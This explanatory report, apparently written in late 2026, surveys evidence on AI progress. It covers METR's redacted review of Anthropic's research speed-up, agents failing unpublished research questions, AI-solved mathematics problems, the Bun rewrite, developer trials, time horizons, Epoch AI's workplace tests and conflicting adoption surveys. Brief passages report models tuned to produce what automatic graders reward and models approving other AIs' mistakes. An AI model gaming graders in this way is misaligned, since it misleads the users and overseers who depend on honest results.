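METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where the redactions affected its findings, but not what was missing. It acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

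That is a reasonable argument, but it could also be used to conceal weak evidence. Sceptics complained about the missing data, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. METR takes no payment from the company but accepts free use of its models. It also criticised Anthropic's August report, which an evaluator concerned only with keeping its access would have been reluctant to do. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. These facts make METR's judgement more credible, but the 80 percent figure is still expert testimony rather than a result others can reproduce.

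### AI working without researchers

AI agents already do well at research tasks that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which agents beat human experts at optimising small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. But researchers also need skills that an automatic score can't test: choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when to start over.

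To test them, the researchers used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, extra computing credit, and web access. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had chosen research directions close to those of the human authors, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They asked other AI tools to review their drafts, and their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. It identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded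 by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw almost all the same failures. Two papers are still a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had also argued publicly that AI would change the economy slowly, so the result suited them, but they did not do the grading. A modest bias could hardly explain scores that low.

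These findings are compatible with METR's because METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If engineering is half of the work, the formula for bottlenecks implies that AI could double the pace of research by making the engineering instantaneous, even if it had no good research ideas. People would still choose the questions, notice dead ends and decide what a result means.

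If AI never learns to do that other half, the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of two. METR saw no significant limits in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the study. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe suggest that research judgement is a different kind of limit, and newer models may already have weakened it. METR's data include models that Anthropic finished training in September or October, after both of the agents' papers had failed. Giving those models new unpublished questions would test their research judgement better than another benchmark.

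### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A company that says AI is accelerating its research can attract investors who want a stake in the leading company and engineers who want to work there. The claim may also influence regulation, since a government that believes this acceleration is dangerous may write rules that only established companies can afford to follow. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, does not mention this.

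A company's reasons to understate its progress are easier to overlook. If it admits that its AI has met a threshold, it has to pay for security and monitoring that may slow its staff down. If an accident happens later, the admission is evidence that the company knew of the danger. The admission can also alarm customers and politicians, and rivals learn from it that the approach works. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

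A company can act on both sets of reasons by making broad claims about its progress while disclosing little in safety reports that would trigger obligations. Anthropic's statements in 2026 partly fit this pattern. Clark's essay in May emphasised how much AI had already automated, while the risk report in August emphasised that the speed-up had not reached twofold. Both may have been sincere, since AI can automate a major part of the work without doubling the pace. But the August report was not what Anthropic would have wanted investors to hear, and METR still judged that it understated the acceleration, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI companies always exaggerate.

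### What the securities filing changed

An American company must file an S-1, which describes its business and risks, before it first sells shares to the public. In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

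Anthropic's S-1 is better evidence of what the company believes than a speech by its chief executive would be. Exaggeration or understatement in an interview or essay carries little risk, but investors who lose money can sue over a false statement in an S-1 or the omission of an important fact. Anthropic would therefore take a risk by inventing an acceleration to raise its share price, or by hiding one, especially after METR had published its findings.

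Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence about what AI can do. A forecast is harder to prove false than a report of something that has already happened, and an investor would have to show that Anthropic did not really hold the expectation or had no sound basis for it. The statement is also less informative than an unprompted one, because METR's report had made it awkward for Anthropic to say nothing.

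A company has good reason to act on expectations, because security takes months to build and waiting for proof of a doubling may mean starting too late. The wording also fits the evidence that current models can't yet do research alone. But it let Anthropic present itself to investors as a leader in the field without conceding that its August report had been wrong, or that it should have had the safeguards in place since July.

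### Amodei's call to slow down

While METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We must pace the frontier*, dated 12 September. He argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist had predicted voluntary slowdowns six days earlier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed.

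Anthropic was asking everyone to slow down while improving its own models twice as fast as before. METR's findings made this look like hypocrisy, but a sincere person in Amodei's position might do the same. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* observes that the first company to automate its research stands to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose two laboratories would each prefer slowing down together to racing, but would least like to slow down alone. Neither will stop first, however worried it is, so the sensible course is to propose that they stop together.

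The self-interested reading is also plausible. If the leading companies all slowed down, they would have less to fear from one another and could spend less on the race. The warning also advertised the technology to investors, and Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial share sale in history. The opponents had interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Trump's administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

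A chief executive gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown unless that support includes a date, a limit and a way for others to check. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access as part of its commitment to "pacing the frontier", which carries some risk for the company because they can publish unwelcome findings. It would show stronger commitment by withholding a finished model from its own researchers for a fixed period, or by accepting a cap on the computing used for training, and letting an evaluator confirm it. METR reported no slowing by the end of October, but that was less than seven weeks after the essay, too soon to tell whether Anthropic would accept the disadvantages of what it had proposed.

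## Finished work in mathematics, programming and research

The strongest evidence that advanced AI has arrived comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems went from answering exam questions with known answers to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. They also finished some very large programming jobs. AI did much worse in trials on ordinary office and research tasks. Difficulty alone can't explain why, since the theorems were far harder than the office tasks.

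### Open problems solved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

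According to Quanta Magazine, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, running on a model that the public cannot use. Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is plausible, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for a later model, at which 130 billion tokens would cost $5.2 million, about five times the prize.

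OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that others had resolved two Millennium problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company used a method from his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counts 63 percent of these problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. One paper made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The points still in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Before October,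 mathematicians could rule out such points only in a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's 199-page paper ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, because famous examples can't show how much of mathematics has changed. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to December. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

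No AI company chose the problems in this ranking, which is an advantage over the "top 500" list behind the claim that OpenAI's October release covered 90 of those open problems. AI systems ranked that list. But this ranking uses mentions, which measure attention rather than difficulty or importance, and a problem with many equivalent forms will collect more of them. The comparison with the past may also be somewhat unfair, because a problem solved in 1995 had less time to become much cited than one that lasted until 2026. Even a large correction for this would leave 2026 far ahead of any earlier year.

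djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October release, 78 of 372. These figures don't support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be done by searching through enough cases.

Counts of papers are a worse guide. METR's *Q* (2026), an August note on the pace of discovery, reports that submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas of mathematics in under a year, but their value is hard to measure. The note also draws a warning from computer security, where the number of known software vulnerabilities had risen sharply but the number that attackers were known to exploit had grown much more slowly.

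### Why a theorem needs so little diffusion

A theorem needs a correct proof, which a computer can check, while a new drug needs trials, a regulator's approval, a factory and doctors willing to prescribe it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs announced their "full confidence" in the proof one day after its release. A graduate student's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely among people sceptical of AI, but anyone who doubted the proof could download the code and run the check, which took some hours.

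Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website, Left to Solve, where volunteers set their own AI agents to work on a public collection of problems. Within days of its launch in late November, the site listed 2,616 solutions, some of them valid proofs of questions that someone had mistranslated into Lean. A person still has to compare the Lean statement with the original question, but that is a small job compared with reading the proof. The formal statement for OpenAI's 199-page paper on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is nine lines long.

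Failure also does little harm in mathematics. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a success rate of 9 percent. That rate would be unacceptable for an accountant preparing tax returns. In mathematics, failed attempts use some computing time but harm nobody, as long as someone can tell them apart from the successes.

That proviso mattered in October because many of the papers had no complete computer check. Leech and colleagues put the share of papers that had one at 42 percent, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with one, or 34 percent. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three had a Lean proof. Fourteen others needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

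Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the new ideas. One of the results is a theoretically faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI. A method that was faster in practice would be worth a great deal of money, but a commenter quoted by thezvi had found no case where this one is. The gain appears only for matrices far larger than anyone uses.

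Many mathematicians would say that producing a proof nobody understands is only part of their job. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports, however, that others soon compressed the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000, and that leading mathematicians were beginning to follow it. So mathematics also has a slow stage, but it comes after the result and doesn't delay it.

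### The cost of checking

The effect of checking on cost takes one line of algebra. Suppose each attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and a share q of attempts succeeds. If the check never makes a mistake, then

cost per accepted result = (c + v)/q

Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The calculation here uses $500 for c and the 9.3 percent success rate for q, and assumes that failed attempts cost the same as successful ones. If the computer check costs almost nothing, a result costs about $5,400. If an expert has to read every attempt and charges $5,000 for each, a result costs about $59,000. Making the AI free would reduce that only to about $54,000, so cheaper AI hardly matters once people do the checking. A more reliable model helps much more, because the expert has fewer attempts to read for each result.

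Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly or not at all because it depends on human time and experience. They argue that chat, image and short coding products succeeded first because a person can judge their output in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs with higher stakes, the gap widens between what they can do and what anyone can afford to check.

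The theory also predicts a shortage of people to do the checking. Experts learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work when they are young, and firms that hand the routine work to AI train fewer experts. Senior staff also write down what they know, and firms use these records to train the systems that replace them.

Catalini and colleagues wrote in February that AI would transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument, which implies that the need for human checking would limit the transformation. They would answer that firms won't wait for the checks. Where checking costs too much, a firm can gain an advantage by using unchecked output and leaving others to bear the risk. If they are right, AI may spread quickly through work that nobody has confirmed it can do, and adoption figures would then overstate how much of that work is good.

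### From Zig to Rust in eleven days

Some programming is almost as easy to check as mathematics. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running programs written in JavaScript, and its developers originally wrote it in a language called Zig. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created it, used Claude to rewrite all 535,496 lines in another language, Rust, in 11 days. He had estimated that a small team would need a full year, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

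Finishing the rewrite in 11 days solved a second problem, because the old program barely changes in that time. When a rewrite takes months, other engineers keep adding features to the old version, and the new one has to catch up. The Pragmatic Engineer describes how this can turn a nine-month estimate into two years.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He therefore works for the company that sells the tool he is praising, and the one-year estimate is his own. Anthropic's use of the port is better evidence than his word that the job was finished. From 17 June, the company included the new version in Claude Code, its main product for programmers, where a bad port would have caused it immediate trouble. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained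 a later version of Bun than any the developers had publicly released. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change, which is a good result for a port.

A port is an unusual job, though, because the old program already defines nearly everything the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results. Nobody had to ask customers what they wanted or decide which features were worth building. Narayanan divides an engineer's work into deciding, writing and delivering. Here AI did the writing, after most of the deciding had been done.

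### METR's trials with developers

Programmers spend more of their time on smaller changes to programs that people already depend on. In early 2025, METR ran a trial of this kind of work with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them about 20 percent.

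The models in that trial are long obsolete, so the 19 percent figure is out of date. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, including the polls in which Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 times.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published its estimates in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18 percent less time with AI (95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits needed 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result was clearly different from zero.

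METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment had become less reliable. Some developers declined to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

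For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would halve the time on five of them and save nothing on the other five, for a true saving of 25 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI is no help, even a perfectly run trial would measure no saving. As AI gets better at some tasks, the trial will include fewer of them.

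Developers who turn down paid work because they would have to do some of it without AI presumably value AI, but this doesn't show that it makes them faster. The first trial showed that developers can value AI even when it slows them down, perhaps because it makes the work more pleasant. Researchers could avoid the problem by assigning the tasks themselves or by randomising whole teams for several months, though few employers would agree to take AI away from a team for that long.

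### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress avoids the need for volunteers. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR gives a model many tasks, most of them in software, and records which ones it completes. Success falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

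p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply the chance falls. At t = h the chance is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that someone can safely hand it two days of work. If b is 1, the same model has an 80 percent horizon of four hours. Its 99 percent horizon is under ten minutes, if the curve holds that far out.

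METR estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In February 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model had completed nearly all of METR's tasks, and few were long enough to show where it would fail. Stronger models have since come out, and a test with too few hard tasks can't rank them precisely.

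Much of the argument about a break with the past depends on extending this line. A work year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 14.5 hours. At seven months per doubling, models would reach a work year around the spring of 2030. Reaching it by the end of 2027 would require a doubling about every three months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's line is misleading because it describes benchmark tasks, which METR chose so that a program could mark them as passed or failed. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. Their work was messier than the benchmark tasks, and the tasks AI could complete were much shorter. The length of the internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success also grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extensions of METR's line would predict.

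This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only five months and has its own selection problem. Staff who get a better model tend to give it harder and vaguer jobs, so the success rate may stay flat even as the model becomes much more useful. METR's tasks don't change in this way, which makes them better for comparing models but worse for predicting how a model will perform at work. Naam acknowledges that METR knows about this gap and has been working to make its tests more realistic.

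Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on checking, as it did with the theorems. Without checks, errors compound, so a system that gets each step right half the time finishes a ten-step job correctly only about 0.1 percent of the time, against about 90 percent for a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If a reliable test follows each step and the system can try each step up to ten times, the 50 percent system completes a step with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent, and the whole job 99 percent of the time. It needs about twice as many attempts as the 99 percent system, but each attempt takes little compute.

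| Chance of success per attempt | Ten steps, no checking | Ten steps, each tested, up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

The right-hand column assumes that the test catches every mistake and that a second attempt is independent of the first. Real systems often repeat their errors, so the true figures would be lower. Even so, a model that does very badly in a job without good tests can do very well in one that has them.

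### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, which publishes benchmarks, has also been testing AI on work that no program can grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks usually compare AI systems with earlier ones, not with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. So Epoch AI gave AI systems tasks that its staff do regularly, which require gathering context and using several tools, and judged the results by the standards it applies to staff work.

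Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each averaging 65 percent.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. Kirgis and colleagues had seen much the same failures when they gave agents unpublished research questions.

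A model can earn 82 percent of the marks and still pass nothing if passing means meeting every requirement. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, it will meet all ten only 14 percent of the time. If it meets each one 65 percent of the time, it will meet all ten about 1 percent of the time. Partial credit is a reasonable way to track progress, but a manager who receives a report with two serious faults still has to find them.

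Even a flawed report can save time. If a researcher would need ten hours to write it but only five to check and repair the AI's version, using AI halves the time. Epoch AI's trial measured whether AI could replace its staff on a task, and a tool can fail that test and still save a great deal of labour.

The trial is limited to a small number of tasks at one unusual organisation, and Epoch AI itself decides what counts as a pass. People judging whether a machine can do their jobs also have some reason to be strict. But Epoch AI sells no model, and strict marking would not explain why it found one leading model so much better than the other.

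OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6.2 Astra gives the opposite ranking. It reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5 percent of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. Both results may be accurate, because a benchmark spells out what is required and colleagues often don't. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published in thezvi, complains that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will reward.

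The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for anyone hoping to save effort by having another AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to share blind spots, so one may approve another's mistakes with great confidence. Lean doesn't have this weakness because it checks proofs against fixed rules of logic rather than judging which proof is better.

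### Work that AI is likely to take over soon

Catalini and colleagues sort work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether anyone can afford to check it. The table uses their names for the categories, but the examples are not theirs.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": formal proofs, porting a program that has good tests | "Runaway Risk Zone": a long market analysis that nobody has time to verify |
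| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": mending a leaking pipe | "Pure Tacit Zone": building trust with a difficult client over several years |

AI has already finished large jobs in the first cell, and how easily results can be checked is the best single predictor of where it will do so next. But an easy check isn't enough by itself. Someone also has to be able to specify the goal at the start, for example with a theorem or an existing program, because a test of the wrong goal only helps an agent reach that wrong goal faster. Mistakes must be harmless until the check catches them. A failed proof wastes perhaps a few hundred dollars of computing, but a self-driving car can't learn to turn left by trying ten times in traffic. And the person who gets the result should be able to use it without asking anyone else to change. Anthropic could put the new Bun into its own product at once, whereas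 a hospital with a better scheduling program has to persuade its nurses to use it.

In physics, some of these conditions can hold while others don't. Defector argues that fields built on deduction will change first and fields built on observation later, since only an experiment can decide between two consistent theories. An AI system may produce a hundred promising theories in an afternoon, but if each takes a year to test in the laboratory, physicists will still test only a handful.

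Employers can move some work from one cell to another. A software company with few automatic tests can write more, and an insurer can record which claims its experts later found to be wrong, then use those records to test an AI system. This takes time and skilled people, and it is the kind of unmeasured investment that the productivity J-curve describes. Outsiders can look for this investment, because a firm that has built ways to check AI's work is much better placed to depend on AI than one that has only bought subscriptions.

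## Why counts of AI users disagree

Most published figures on AI adoption treat those two kinds of firm alike, because they count who uses or pays for AI, not how much depends on it. Even those counts disagree. *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, a November 2025 Economist article carried by Mint, put the share of Americans using AI at work at 11 percent. Three months later, another Economist article carried by Mint gave 41 percent for that same November. The 11 percent came from a survey of businesses and the 41 percent from a survey of workers. Estimates also varied in mid-2024, when the results of 16 surveys ranged from about 5 to 40 percent, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026).

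Four widely quoted measures from 2026 differ in whom they count and how. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports its latest result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, surveys workers. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses payments that businesses make through Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company. OpenAI counts its own users, and Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports the total.

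| | Census business survey | Worker survey | Ramp payments | OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 24.2% (19 October to 1 November) | 45.2% (second quarter) | 56.8% (October) | 1.2 billion |
| Unit counted | Businesses with employees | Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 | Businesses | Users worldwide |
| Sample | About 200,000 businesses per round, from a pool of 1.2 million | Nationally representative online survey | More than 70,000 US businesses that use Ramp | OpenAI's own users |
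| Period | Last two weeks | None stated | One month | One week |
| Question or test | Did the business use AI, now called "Super Intelligence", in any business function? | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Did the business pay an AI company? | Any use, for work or not |
| Likely bias | Too low, if the person answering doesn't know what staff use | Too high, if people who answer online surveys are keener on AI | Too high for the whole economy, because Ramp's customers are not typical, but it misses free tools | Far too high as a guide to work, and people with several accounts may count more than once |

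### Three wordings in a year

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". When it interviewed respondents, it found that some had answered no because they didn't see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others had left out the AI they used for hiring or accounting. From 17 November it asked about "any of its business functions" instead. According to EIG, an American research group, the share of businesses reporting AI use was 10 percent in September, before the change, and 17.3 percent in November, after it.

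Some of that jump could be real growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the old measure grew by 68 percent in the year to September. At that pace, 10 percent would have risen to 10.9 percent two months later, so the new wording probably accounts for about 6.4 of the 7.3 extra percentage points.

Ramp welcomed the change in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, after its economist had demanded it for nearly a year. The article also reports that a Census economist had opposed the change because the bureau would have to start its series again. The new question is closer to what most people mean by using AI, but the old series ended just as The Economist was reporting that adoption had stalled, and nobody can extend it to check whether it had. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the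 bureau's data that under the new question, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

The next change of wording came from a claim that advanced AI had arrived. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order announcing "a new era of Super Intelligence" and directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text. From 19 October, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI.

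In the first results after the change, the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. The share answering yes slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, but the share answering no fell further, from 65.8 to 61.9 percent. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the yes share therefore rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, so the slip may not mean that adoption fell. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so two consecutive results come from different businesses. Comparing the same businesses' answers before and after the change would be a better test.

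### Counting firms and counting people

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of businesses were using AI in early May. The Bureau also surveys households, and its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers in March said they had used AI on the job.

One reason for the gap is that a count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 18 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI, then 22 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 38 percent of all workers. This can't be the whole explanation, because The Economist had already weighted its 11 percent by employment. Another reason is that employees can use a free chatbot without telling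 whoever fills in the survey form for their firm.

Surveys of workers disagree less than their headlines suggest. Bick and colleagues put AI use at 45 percent, the polling company Gallup at 50 percent, and the Census Bureau at 55 percent. Gallup's figure includes anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). The Census Bureau asked about 11 separate tasks, which may have reminded people of uses they had forgotten, and its examples of AI included voice recognition, whereas Bick and colleagues asked only about generative AI.

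Most of the difference disappears when the surveys are compared over the same period. Of the workers whom the Census Bureau counted as users, 30 percent had not used AI in the previous week. That leaves about 38.5 percent of all workers who had, close to the 39.2 percent that Bick and colleagues found for the same period. Of the same Census Bureau users, 24 percent had used AI every day. That is 13 percent of all workers, the same as Gallup's figure for daily use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, puts daily use for work below 10 percent, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). But the OECD surveyed adults in 62 countries, whether or not they had jobs.

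Figures for small businesses are harder to reconcile. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) cites a U.S. Chamber of Commerce report that 66 percent of them use AI. In the Census data that Willison charted, the share was between 21 and 24 percent for every size of firm below 50 employees. The Chamber lobbies for business, and its report also emphasises small businesses' worries about a patchwork of state AI laws. A large number of users makes that complaint more persuasive. Goldman Sachs found a rate of 86 percent, but it surveyed 2,473 alumni of its own entrepreneurship programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) warns that these alumni don't represent small businesses in general.

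Such warnings easily get lost. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, opens by stating that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. The figure came from Ramp and covered only Ramp's customers. Further down, the post lists what the data leave out, including free tools and AI built into other software.

Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory, but Ramp still has to decide which payments count. It originally reported that 36.8 percent of its businesses paid OpenAI in December 2025, the highest share up to then. After a change in method, its figure for October 2025 is now 40.6 percent. Earlier in 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". By October of that year, the share was about 56 percent and growing slowly,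 and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* suggested that adoption was at the top of its S-curve. The two statements imply very different ceilings on adoption, although Ramp had better data than almost anyone.

### From users to hours

If 40 percent of workers use AI for 5 percent of their hours, and everyone works equally long, workers use AI for 0.40 × 0.05, or 2 percent, of all working hours. The result is also 2 percent if only 10 percent of workers use AI, but for 20 percent of their hours. The first economy has four times as many AI users as the second but the same amount of AI-assisted work.

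FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that people in the survey by Bick and colleagues used generative AI during 6.3 percent of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. Dividing 6.3 by 39.2, the percentage of workers who had used it in the week surveyed, shows that users spent an average of about 16 percent of their work hours with it, or six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for 2024 gives roughly 15 percent, so most of the growth in hours came from new users rather than heavier use by existing ones.

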